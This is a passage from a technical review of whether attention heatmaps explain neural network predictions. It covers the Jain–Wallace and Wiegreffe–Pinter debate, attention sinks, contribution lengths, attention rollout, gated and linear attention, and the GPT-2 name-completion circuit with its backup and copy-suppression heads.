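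The test only shows whether a model could perform well without learned attention weights. A model that has learned to use them may still depend on them. On IMDB, Vashishth and colleagues' model lost 0.8 percentage points when they trained it with uniform weights, but 6.3 points when they made the weights uniform only after training.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random seeds, to measure how much attention weights vary between training runs. On SST, the weights stayed similar. For patients whom the model classified as not diabetic, they varied widely, so it is less remarkable that Jain and Wallace found very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. This weakens Jain and Wallace's result for those patients, but it doesn't show that the heatmaps explain the predictions. A negative diagnosis rests largely on the absence of certain words,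 and a heatmap has no obvious position in the text at which to mark an absence.

**Frozen weights in a simpler model.** They took the LSTM model's weights and built them into a model that processes each word without its context. If the weights fall on informative words, they should help this model too. The last four columns of the table give its F1 scores with different weights:

| Task | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, uniform | Simple model, uniform | Simple model, its own weights | Simple model, LSTM's weights | Simple model, alternative weights |
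|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the simple model did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. This is strong evidence that ordinary training puts attention on words that carry information about the answer.

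**A separately trained alternative.** Instead of searching for substitutes text by text, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to imitate the predictions of the first while attending elsewhere. For each text, training minimised

TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

where a is the alternative model, b is the original and λ sets how strongly the training rewards different attention.

Such models exist, though on some tasks performance falls as attention diverges from the original. On IMDB, one alternative reached an average JSD of 0.615 from the original, close to the maximum, while its predictions differed by only 0.022 on average and its F1 score was 0.905. On diabetes, an alternative with a JSD of 0.646 had an F1 score of 0.690, worse than the LSTM with uniform weights. On SST, attention could diverge almost freely. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that Jain and Wallace considerably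 exaggerated how easily attention can change without affecting the output, but they accept that most of their results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tried the alternative models' weights in the simple model (last column of the table). On SST and IMDB, these weights performed much worse than uniform ones. They see this as evidence that the alternatives are not equally good explanations.

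But the simple model has no context, so the test shows only whether the highlighted words are informative on their own. The alternative LSTM reads from those positions and classifies reviews as well as the original does. Its heatmap accurately shows where it reads but is a poor guide to which words supply the evidence, presumably because the encoder has moved that evidence into the states it reads. Bastings and Filippova cite a related method that trains models to put little weight on certain words while still relying on them. These models make a stronger case against heatmaps than Jain and Wallace's substitute weights, because a real network produces the misleading weights.

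### What a substitute weighting counts against

Jain and Wallace concede that a network may be unlikely to produce their substitute weights. Whether the substitutes count against the original heatmap depends on what someone uses the heatmap to claim.

They do not affect the claims about location or contribution. The network did read where the heatmap shows. If "waste" had a weight of 0.9 and a z of −4.6, it added −4.14 to the score that produced the negative verdict, even if another word could have added as much.

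The substitutes count against the claim that the prediction depended on reading "waste". Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection is less persuasive here, because an ablation also puts a network into a state it would not reach on its own, and rejecting all such states would rule out most tests of dependence. A bigger weakness is that Jain and Wallace searched for the substitutes. A successful search shows that at least one other read would have been enough, which is almost certain for a two-class model with 179 states. Shuffling is more informative because it shows what happens under typical alternatives. The shuffling results indicate that the diabetic cases and the question-answering models depended on their attention weights, while many text classifications hardly did.

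Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", so another explanation doesn't refute it. This argument works for plausible explanations, because several stories can make sense of the same decision. They accept that Jain and Wallace's demand for uniqueness is well defined for faithful explanations. They write that if a model can produce very different attention weights for the same prediction, attention analysis has not explained how the model's inputs lead to its outputs.

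The original and substitute heatmaps record two different computations that happen to end in the same result, and only one of them took place. This leaves a gap in Jain and Wallace's argument that the substitute is an equally plausible explanation of the output. If a review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", either may be enough for a negative verdict, and a heatmap that highlights "awful" is not wrong just because "dreadful" would have been enough too. But the heatmap can't support the claim that the verdict was negative because the model read "awful" and not something else. Jain and Wallace's more careful wording is close to this, saying that one can't conclude that the model made a prediction because it attended to the input in a specific way.

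### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about whether the dispute is settled. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side, and *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) says the direct use of attention weights is still debated. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), a physics paper, overstates the agreement when it describes a consensus that attention maps provide at least "an" explanation. Mondal and Jagtap repeat Jain and Wallace's criticisms but note that people still widely use attention maps for debugging.

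Some later work tests a particular use of attention instead of addressing the general question. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) agrees with Wiegreffe and Pinter, then removes the sentences with the most attention from each legal case to see whether the predicted statutes change. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) compares the attention weights of recurrent models with human annotations and describes this as a test of plausibility, not faithfulness.

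The dispute also extends to transformers, where many sets of weights can likewise produce the same attention output. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), Dangal and Shakya tested whether language models predict better when they attend more to articles, prepositions and punctuation. They added a constant to the scores of these tokens in every head, which raised the average attention on them by 16–24% in the two models they report figures for. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or a small LLaMA model, and in a third model, gains and losses roughly cancelled out. They verified the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens. Because they changed all heads at once, the results are evidence against treating average attention as a cause of good predictions, but they don't rule out a causal role for individual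 heads.

Other interventions did change answers. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) studied image questions that a model could answer using extra internal reasoning steps. The researchers removed those steps, then changed only how the model distributed its attention over the image while it answered. This restored some of the correct answers, but only 49–60% of them even with the best attention the researchers could specify. Attention therefore helped cause the answers but did not fully explain them.

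Even a successful intervention doesn't settle what a component does, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) illustrates with an example from neuroscience. Temporarily silencing one brain region in a zebra finch stops its song at once, but the bird recovers its song after permanent damage to the same region. Sudden silencing also disrupts circuits further along, so its effect doesn't measure what the region itself contributes. In neural networks, later components can also partly compensate for a missing attention head, to a degree that varies from input to input. Jain and Wallace's demand that heatmaps exclude rival explanations therefore applies equally to the experiments that have replaced them.

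## Transformer language models: high attention on tokens that contribute little

Jain and Wallace asked whether a prediction would stay the same if the attention moved to other tokens. Transformer language models raise a more basic problem, because many heads put most of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever it is, even though it contributes almost nothing. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

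### How the sink came to light

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, came across the sink while trying to run language models on endless text. A model stores the key and value vectors of every earlier token so that later tokens can read them, and this store grows with the text. An obvious way to limit it is to keep only the most recent tokens. The researchers tried this with Llama-2-13B, a language model from Meta, on a book of 65,000 tokens. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step:

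| What the model could read | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 tokens | 5,158 |
| The first four tokens and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| Four line breaks in place of the first four tokens, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

The opening words of a book are unlikely to matter much tens of thousands of tokens later, and replacing them with line breaks worked nearly as well. The model needed tokens at those positions, but their content made little difference. Heatmaps of the smaller Llama-2-7B, averaged over 256 sentences, suggested why. Heads in the first two layers favoured recent tokens, while heads in all later layers attended heavily to the first token.

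The perplexity of 5,158 also shows that ablation can mislead. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and the other tokens share 0.1. If someone deletes the first token, the softmax rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, so each becomes ten times larger. In Serrano and Smith's experiments, this rescaling kept the read at a normal size, but when there is a sink, it makes the read unusually large. The model's predictions get much worse after the deletion, but this doesn't show that the model was retrieving anything from the deleted token. A better test of whether the model uses the token's content would keep the token's key, and so its weight, and replace only its value vector.

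The harm from dropping the first token also varies between models. Falcon-7B had a perplexity of 17.90 when it could attend only to the latest 2,048 tokens, compared with 12.12 when it could also attend to the first token.

### Weight and length

A position contributes its weight multiplied by its value vector, so the length of that vector matters as much as the weight:

| Token | Weight | Length of value vector | Length of contribution |
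|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| A later word | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |

In a heatmap, the first token would have nine times the weight of the later word, but the later word contributes more than five times as much.

Attention sinks in real models resemble the first row. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token's value vectors in LLaMA3-8B are much shorter than the average for other tokens. Its keys are also short, which should lower its attention scores, but they point in nearly the same direction as the queries of later tokens, which raises the scores by more. The first token can attend only to itself, so its vectors don't depend on the rest of the text. In effect, every head can put weight on the first token, whatever text follows, and retrieve little content from it.

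Gu and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token an average attention weight above 0.3. On ordinary text, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B and 77% of those in GPT2-XL had one. On sequences of random tokens, the figure for LLaMA3-8B was still 91%, so the sink has little to do with meaning. It disappeared when the input was a single repeated token, because every position then holds the same vector and none stands out.

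*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that shows what the sink is for. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the special token that marks the beginning of the text. In the paper's example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the beginning token the shortest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere. A bright cell over the beginning token therefore means that the head is changing almost nothing.

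### Why the weight has to go somewhere

Xiao and colleagues attribute attention sinks to the softmax, which makes a head's weights sum to 1 even when no token is relevant. The excess weight tends to go to the first token because every later token can attend to it. Gu and colleagues tested this explanation by training models with an alternative to the softmax that scores each position separately, without making the weights sum to 1. No sinks appeared in models of up to 1 billion parameters.

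Barbero and colleagues argue that many heads are idle because this protects the model from over-mixing. Each attention block blends vectors from different positions, and after many layers the vectors could become too similar to be useful. A head that attends to the sink leaves them nearly unchanged.

Their evidence is mixed in quality. They changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect on the other tokens' vectors in Gemma 7B. The change spread much further when they removed the beginning token, but removing that token can break a model in other ways. In small models they had trained with the token always first, removing it raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Some of the extra spread in Gemma may come from the same kind of breakdown.

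The training experiments avoid this problem. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on 128 tokens at a time and much more common in those trained on longer texts, as the over-mixing account predicts. The account also predicts more sinks in larger models, and in Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with an average weight above 0.8 on the beginning token rose from 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model to 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the larger model, with 16,128 heads, may have more specialized heads that are not needed for a given text.

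### What vector lengths change in the maps

Earlier studies of BERT had found that its heads attend strongly to punctuation and to two special tokens, one at the start of the input and one that separates passages. Changing the weights on the separator made little difference to BERT's predictions, which was puzzling if attention measured importance. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, explained the puzzle by plotting the length of each contribution,

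‖α f(x)‖

instead of the weight α alone. Here f(x) is the value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it, and ‖ ‖ denotes the length of a vector.

"Attention Is Not Only a Weight" (Kobayashi et al., 2020) analyzed 992 Wikipedia passages run through BERT. It measured each token's contribution by multiplying its attention weight by the length of its transformed vector. Special tokens, commas and periods had large weights, but their contributions were generally small. For the separator token, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so heads that gave it the most weight tended to give it the shortest vectors. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their weights were no smaller, so a heatmap of weights could not show that BERT had learned to discount them.

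Kobayashi and colleagues trained transformers to translate German into English, used attention to guess which German word each English word corresponds to, and checked the guesses against a reference alignment. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using weights and 25.0% using contribution lengths, compared with 28.4% for a standard alignment program. Heads in this layer attended to the German source of the English word the model had just received as input. In later layers, they tended to attend to the source of the word the model was about to output, so someone who labels the rows with the wrong word could mistake a good alignment for a bad one.

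Vector length is still an incomplete measure of contribution. Two vectors of length 5 that point in opposite directions cancel out, yet both would look important on a map of vector lengths. A long vector can also lower the probability of the word it came from, as happens with some heads in GPT-2.

### Giving heads another way to switch off

If heads use the sink to switch off, they shouldn't need it once they have another off switch. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, built one. They multiply the output of each head, entry by entry, by a gate:

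o′ = o ∘ σ(W x)

The vector x belongs to the token that is doing the reading, W is a learned matrix, and σ squeezes each entry into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers, most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, trained several versions of a 15-billion-parameter model:

| Version | Mean gate value | Average weight on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 46.7% |
| Gate for each entry of a head's output | 0.12 | 4.8% |
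| One gate per head | 0.17 | 7.3% |
| Gate on the value vectors | 0.22 | 29.7% |
| Gate for each entry, never below 0.5 | 0.65 | 45.1% |

The most informative result is in the last row, where the gate works like the one in the second row except that it can't close. With this gate, the sink stayed almost as strong as without a gate. The gate on the value vectors removed only part of the sink. It depends on the token being attended to, so it can't switch a head off for one attending token and leave it on for another. Together, these results are good evidence that heads use the sink as an off switch.

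Gating also improved the model, lowering perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76 when each entry had its own gate. When Qiu and colleagues extended the context of a smaller model to 128,000 tokens, it scored 58.8 on a long-text benchmark with gates, compared with 31.7 without them.

Gated models are not necessarily easier to interpret from heatmaps. A gated head might put a weight of 0.9 on "office" while a gate value of 0.01 lets almost nothing through. In a model with a sink, readers who know about sinks can recognise an idle head by its bright first column, but an idle gated head could look as if it were retrieving a fact. Readers therefore need to see the gate values alongside a plot of its weights.

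### Tracing mixed vectors back to words

Correcting for vector length shows how much a position contributes, but not which words its vector came from. Brunner and colleagues found that in BERT, most of the information mixed into a position's vector comes from nearby tokens, and that distant tokens contribute more in deeper layers.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace information back to the input words. They average the weights over all heads in a layer to get a table W. To include the bypass around each attention block, they mix W in equal parts with the identity matrix I, which stands for every position keeping its own content. They then multiply the tables of all the layers:

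A = ½W + ½I

R = A_L … A_2 A_1

Suppose that in layer 1 of a two-layer model, the position of "office" gives "Mary" a weight of 0.8 and itself 0.2, while the final token attends only to itself. In layer 2, the final token puts all its weight on "office". Under rollout, each position keeps half of its own content and takes the other half according to its attention weights. The vector at "office" is therefore 0.4 "Mary" and 0.6 "office" after layer 1. After layer 2, the vector at the final token is 0.5 its own content, 0.3 "office" and 0.2 "Mary", although the heatmap of layer 2 would show no weight on "Mary".

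Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. For "the key to the cabinets", the model has to use "key" and ignore "cabinets". To measure each word's influence, Abnar and Zuidema replaced it with an "unknown" token and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. Across 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation between these changes and the last layer's raw attention was 0.29. With rollout, it was 0.71, but raw attention in the first layer had already reached 0.69. Rollout hardly helped on a sentiment model, where its correlation with gradients was 0.13, compared with 0.09 for raw attention.

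Rollout treats attention weights as shares of information, regardless of vector length, and ignores the layers between attention blocks that transform each vector separately. Its formula includes skip connections (the bypasses around blocks), contrary to what Mondal and Jagtap write, but always gives them a weight of one half, however much the block changes the vector.

Attention sinks make the first assumption lead to large errors. If every later token gives the first token a weight of 0.8 in every layer, rollout assigns 0.4 of each vector to the first token at every step, and the share from all other tokens shrinks to 0.6 of its previous size. After ten layers, that share is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Rollout would therefore attribute about 99.4% of the final vector to the first token, even though that token contributed almost nothing.

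Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout would favour early tokens in models where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, as in most language models. *AtMan* (2023) reports a test on such a model. For questions about a passage, rollout picked out the relevant text with a mean average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for a method that manipulates the attention and measures the effect on the output. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses rollout more cautiously, applying terms such as "information flow" only to what the rollout formula passes along, not to how the model's vectors change.

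### Different weights, same output

Even within a single head, a heatmap can contain detail that has no effect on the output. The proof by Brunner and colleagues that different weights can produce the same read in a long enough text is easiest to see with three tokens and value vectors that have a single entry:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 2 | 3 | |
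| Weights A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Weights B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Effective attention | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 2.0 |

Heatmap A is brightest in the middle and heatmap B is darkest there, but the rest of the network receives the same number.

The last row is effective attention, the remedy that Brunner and colleagues suggested, which removes the part of the weights that cancels out in the output. When they applied it to BERT, the peak on the separator token in the middle layers disappeared, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found from vector lengths. Effective and raw attention were identical in texts shorter than 64 tokens, the number of dimensions in BERT's value vectors, and diverged as texts got longer.

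But the example also shows that effective attention can't be used to tell which of the two reads took place. It depends only on the value vectors and the output, so it is the same for A and B. It therefore helps support the claim about contribution but weakens the one about location. Its entries also add up to 0.86 instead of 1, and in other cases some are negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) addresses this second problem with a different correction, "efficient" attention, which removes the ambiguity but keeps the weights nonnegative and summing to 1.

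Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that the proof doesn't account for how weights are computed. A head computes them from queries and keys, using the same keys for every query in the text. If keys have 64 entries and the text has 500 tokens, the 500-by-500 table of scores can have at most 64 linearly independent rows. The head may therefore be unable to produce many of the alternative weights in the proof. Wiegreffe and Pinter raised a similar objection to substitute weights in recurrent models. The objection narrows the result without overturning it, and Bhardwaj and colleagues accept that weights can still fail to be unique. They propose shorter keys or longer value vectors, and report that these changes did not harm performance on ten text-classification datasets.

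### Moving attention onto function words

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026), Dangal and Shakya start from the idea that articles, prepositions and punctuation form a relay chain that passes information along a sentence. If so, more attention to these tokens should help a model use earlier text. To test this, they raised the attention on the tokens by adding a bonus of up to 2 to their scores.

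With the largest bonus, the average weight at a distance of five tokens rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B, an older Meta model, and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. These are increases of 16% and 24%. The effects did not match the prediction:

| Model | Runs | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
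| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Up to 2.8 points better at short distances, up to 1.5 points worse at longer ones, about zero overall |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Up to 5.0 points worse |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does but does not cause it. The experiment supports this only modestly. The points in the table measure "degradation", which they treat as behavioural, but their formula for it is in terms of attention weights. The intervention was also weaker than the size of the bonus suggests. A bonus of 2 multiplies a token's share before normalisation by e², or about 7.4, so a single favoured token with a small weight would have gained several hundred per cent. The average rose much less, perhaps because function words are common and compete with one another for the same total. OPT's starting figure of 0.0113 is also its average for all tokens at that distance, so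 the check may have included tokens that received no bonus.

A second experiment tested whether models whose attention falls off faster with distance are worse at retrieving facts. Each text stated four facts about people with invented names, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three. When the fact was 10 tokens back, LLaMA-3.2-1B succeeded 35.5% of the time and OPT-1.3B 36.0%. At 80 tokens, they scored 58.5% and 84.0%. This gap is what the attention hypothesis predicts, because LLaMA's attention falls off faster than OPT's, though Dangal and Shakya present it as the opposite. Both models improved with distance while their attention declined, which is better evidence for their conclusion, but the spacing between the facts also changed.

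### Layers with no weights to plot

All these methods start from attention weights, and some recent open models no longer compute them in many of their layers. They replace ordinary attention with linear attention, which keeps a memory matrix S of fixed size instead of storing every token. In the simplest version, the layer adds each new token to the matrix and reads the matrix with the current query:

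S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

o_t = S_t q_t

The memory doesn't grow with the text, so long inputs need far fewer computing resources. But the layer has no softmax and doesn't produce a list of weights over earlier tokens.

Multiplying out the equations gives o_t = Σ_i (k_i · q_t) v_i, so a researcher can reconstruct a coefficient, k_i · q_t, for each token. These coefficients can be negative and need not sum to 1, so they aren't each token's share of what is retrieved. They also show how stored items interfere. If "office" has the key (1, 0) and "hallway" has the key (0.6, 0.8), the query (1, 0) returns the value for "office" plus 0.6 times the value for "hallway".

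Many versions add gates that control what the memory keeps. Qiu and colleagues mention several, including RetNet, Lightning Attention and Gated Delta Networks. If a gate shrinks the memory to 0.9 of its size at every step, a token from 50 steps ago keeps only 0.5% of its strength. In Gated Delta Networks, a new token can also partly erase older ones with similar keys, much as the Neural Turing Machine erased before it wrote. How much of a fact remains then depends on what the layer has stored since.

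If a model uses linear attention in three of every four layers, heatmaps cover only the remaining quarter. Those ordinary attention layers read vectors that the linear layers have already mixed. A linear layer may also complete a retrieval early, as Mamba's first layer did in an experiment by Arora and colleagues. If a linear layer has already retrieved Mary's whereabouts, the attention layers above it do not have to attend to the sentence about her, and their heatmaps will not show the retrieval.

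## The name-completion circuit in GPT-2: heads that attend to the answer and lower its probability

Some heads in GPT-2 small put much of their attention weight on the correct answer but make it less likely. Their weights are misleading in a different way from those on an attention sink, which gets a large weight but contributes almost nothing. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports these heads in a study of how the model continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and similar prompts.

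The next word should be "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects. For each sentence they compared the logits of the two names, which are the scores the model gives them as possible next tokens before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences, the right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and it was higher in 99.3% of the sentences.

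### Where a head reads and what it writes

An attention head's query and key matrices determine its attention weights. Its value and output matrices determine what it writes when it attends to a token, and a heatmap does not show this output.

Let α_i be the weight on token i and f(x_i) the transformed value vector, which is what the head writes per unit of weight. Let w_Mary and w_John be the vectors from which the model computes the two names' logits. Leaving aside a final rescaling step, the head's direct contribution to Mary's lead is

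Σ_i α_i (w_Mary − w_John) · f(x_i)

Suppose two heads have identical heatmaps, with a weight of 0.6 on "Mary", 0.1 on "John", and the rest on a token that has no effect. Per unit of weight, the first head adds 3 to the logit of whichever name it attends to, and the second subtracts 3. The first then raises Mary's lead over John by 0.6 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5, and the second lowers it by 1.5.

### Activation patching

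To measure these effects in the real model, Wang and colleagues used a form of activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal state with the corresponding part from another run. It works like this:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on a sentence from the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", and save the outputs again.
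3. Run the original sentence once more, but give one head its output from step 2 and hold all the other heads at their outputs from step 1.
4. Measure how much Mary's lead over John has changed.

The second sentence keeps the grammar but has no repeated name, so the replacement removes the information needed to choose between Mary and John. Holding the other heads fixed isolates the head's direct effect on the logits. In ordinary activation patching, the later heads' outputs change in response, so the result also includes the effect of those changes.

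Three heads turned out to raise the right name's lead strongly, and two lowered it. Wang and colleagues call them name movers and negative name movers. The numbers give the layer and the head, both counted from 0:

| | Name movers | Negative heads |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Attention from the last position | Mostly to the right name (0.59 on average) | Similar |
| Direct effect on the right name's lead | Raises it | Lowers it |
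| Copying test | Over 95% (average head: under 20%) | 98% with the sign reversed (average head: 12%) |

Wang and colleagues ran the copying test without using the attention weights. They took the vector at a name early in the network, passed it through the head's value and output matrices, and checked whether that name was among the five tokens the result promoted most. For the negative heads, they reversed the sign of the matrices' product to check whether the name was among the five tokens the head suppressed most.

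### Why the name movers attend to Mary

Choosing the right name seems to take more than one head. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), a single-head toy model attended about equally to both names and gave each a probability of about 0.5.

In GPT-2 small, four heads in layers 7 and 8 attend from the last position to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. What they write changes the name movers' queries, which reduces the attention to "John". Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads, S being the subject of the sentence. Their output carries both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the heads' output with output from altered sentences:

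| What the S-inhibition heads supplied | Right name's lead |
|---|---|
| Original information | 3.55 |
| The wrong name, the right position | 1.77 |
| The right name, the wrong position | −0.99 |
| Both wrong | −3.16 |

When both were wrong, the name movers attended to "John" and the model preferred "John". This is much stronger evidence than a heatmap would be that the answer depends on where these heads attend, although other heads also received the altered output and may have added to the effect.

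Wang and colleagues summarise the procedure as finding the names, discarding any that occur twice and outputting the one that remains. They tested it by inserting an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice before the blank. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% normally. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not explain the increase.

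The full circuit has 26 heads. It kept 87% of the model's lead when Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all the other heads with their averages. But it is still incomplete. They searched for the worst case and found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model very differently, by up to 3.09 logits.

### Backup heads and the ambiguous null result

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the right answer's lead fell by only 5%, because other heads changed what they contributed. The researchers identified eight of these as backup name movers, some of which had already behaved much like name movers before the removal. The negative heads became less negative, and head 10.7 even began to help the right answer.

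So if ablating a head doesn't change the output, the head may not matter, or other parts of the network may be making up for its loss. Serrano and Smith met a similar problem when erasing a sentence left a decision unchanged because other sentences held the same evidence. In GPT-2, the input stays the same, but the rest of the network processes it differently once the head is removed.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) separated the two possibilities by preventing the compensation. In their set-up, removing the name movers lowered the lead from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They then removed the name movers again but held the backup heads at their normal outputs, which lowered the lead by a further 0.57. So the small drop in the first experiment greatly understates what the name movers contribute to an ordinary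 answer.

Backup heads are hard to find in advance. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely idle backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component when the intact model is measured one component at a time. Their method measures how much the effect of ablating a head grows after the name movers are removed. It ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. That comparison somewhat favours their method, because Wang and colleagues had also chosen the backup heads by their effects after removing the name movers. But the eight heads it ranked highest also passed the freezing test, with a loss of 0.90 when held at their normal outputs.

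### Copy suppression

Wang and colleagues speculated that heads that lower the correct answer's probability hedge against confident mistakes. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found a more specific function, which is to suppress predictions that repeat an earlier word. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which raises the probability of the correct word, "war".

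In the sentence about Mary, the name movers have already promoted "Mary" by the time head 10.7 acts, and the head attends to "Mary" largely because of that. The bright cell in its heatmap is therefore a result of the model having already found the answer, rather than the retrieval itself.

McDougall and colleagues used the head's weights to test separately which tokens it suppresses and which it attends to. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the token the head attends to is among the ten it suppresses most. In 95.7% of cases, the head's query best matches the token the model is predicting. Both tests use idealised vectors that each represent a single token, so the researchers also tested the head on real text. Removing everything it does except copy suppression preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

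The mechanism also explains part of the compensation. Without the name movers there is less to suppress, so the negative heads attend less to "Mary" and lower its logit less. The backup heads attend more to "Mary" and raise its logit, so both a decrease and an increase in attention on the heatmaps can help the right answer. In the experiment by McDougall and colleagues, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the compensation among later heads. It is less clear what triggers the backup heads, because removing from their input the direction that represents the predicted name hardly affected most of them.

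### How much does the network repair?

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads arise from dropout in training. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same compensation in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. They call it self-repair and measure it as the gap between a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit and the drop in that logit when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

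They ablated individual heads on ordinary text. Self-repair was common in later layers but usually incomplete, and it varied so much from token to token that they doubted it had a single mechanism. Some of it, possibly 30%, involves no other head at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides its final vector by a number S that grows with the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so S falls to S′ and everything that remains gets larger:

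change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

If the original logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. This drop is less than half the direct effect, even though no component is doing anything new.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue for a single explanation, that the parts that seem to react to an ablation were already opposing the signal and simply stop when it is removed. They mixed the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9, in graded amounts, with those heads' outputs on the same sentence with the names swapped. The contributions of seven of the ten later heads they tested changed linearly with the amount mixed in, and all seven opposed the name movers. Removing the name movers' preference for the right name raised head 10.7's contribution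 by about 0.89 logits, seven times as much as for any other head.

A straight line is evidence against the idea that these heads stay idle until something breaks. But the doses held out as a check all lay within the fitted range, so they could not rule out other smooth curves. The account fits head 10.7 well, since copy suppression operates in the intact model. It is less convincing for the backup heads, because none of them changed by more than 0.13 logits and two barely responded, whereas Gong and colleagues saw the backup heads' joint contribution rise by 1.11. The two teams removed different sets of heads and measured contributions differently, so the gap doesn't refute either result.

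The amount of repair also depends on the size of the model. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed heads that attend to the right name and copy it from six Pythia models, and compared the models at the point where the lost direct contribution was 0.5 logits:

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Restored by the rest of the network | About 0.55 | About 0.12 |
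| Change in the right name's lead | +0.05 | −0.38 |
| Copy suppression in the intact model | About 1.1 | 0.2 |

In the smallest model, removing heads that supported the answer made the answer slightly stronger. Anyone relying on ablation alone would have concluded that these heads were useless or harmful. The largest model has much less suppression for ablation to remove, so ablation there came closer to measuring what the heads contribute.

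### Explaining attention through features

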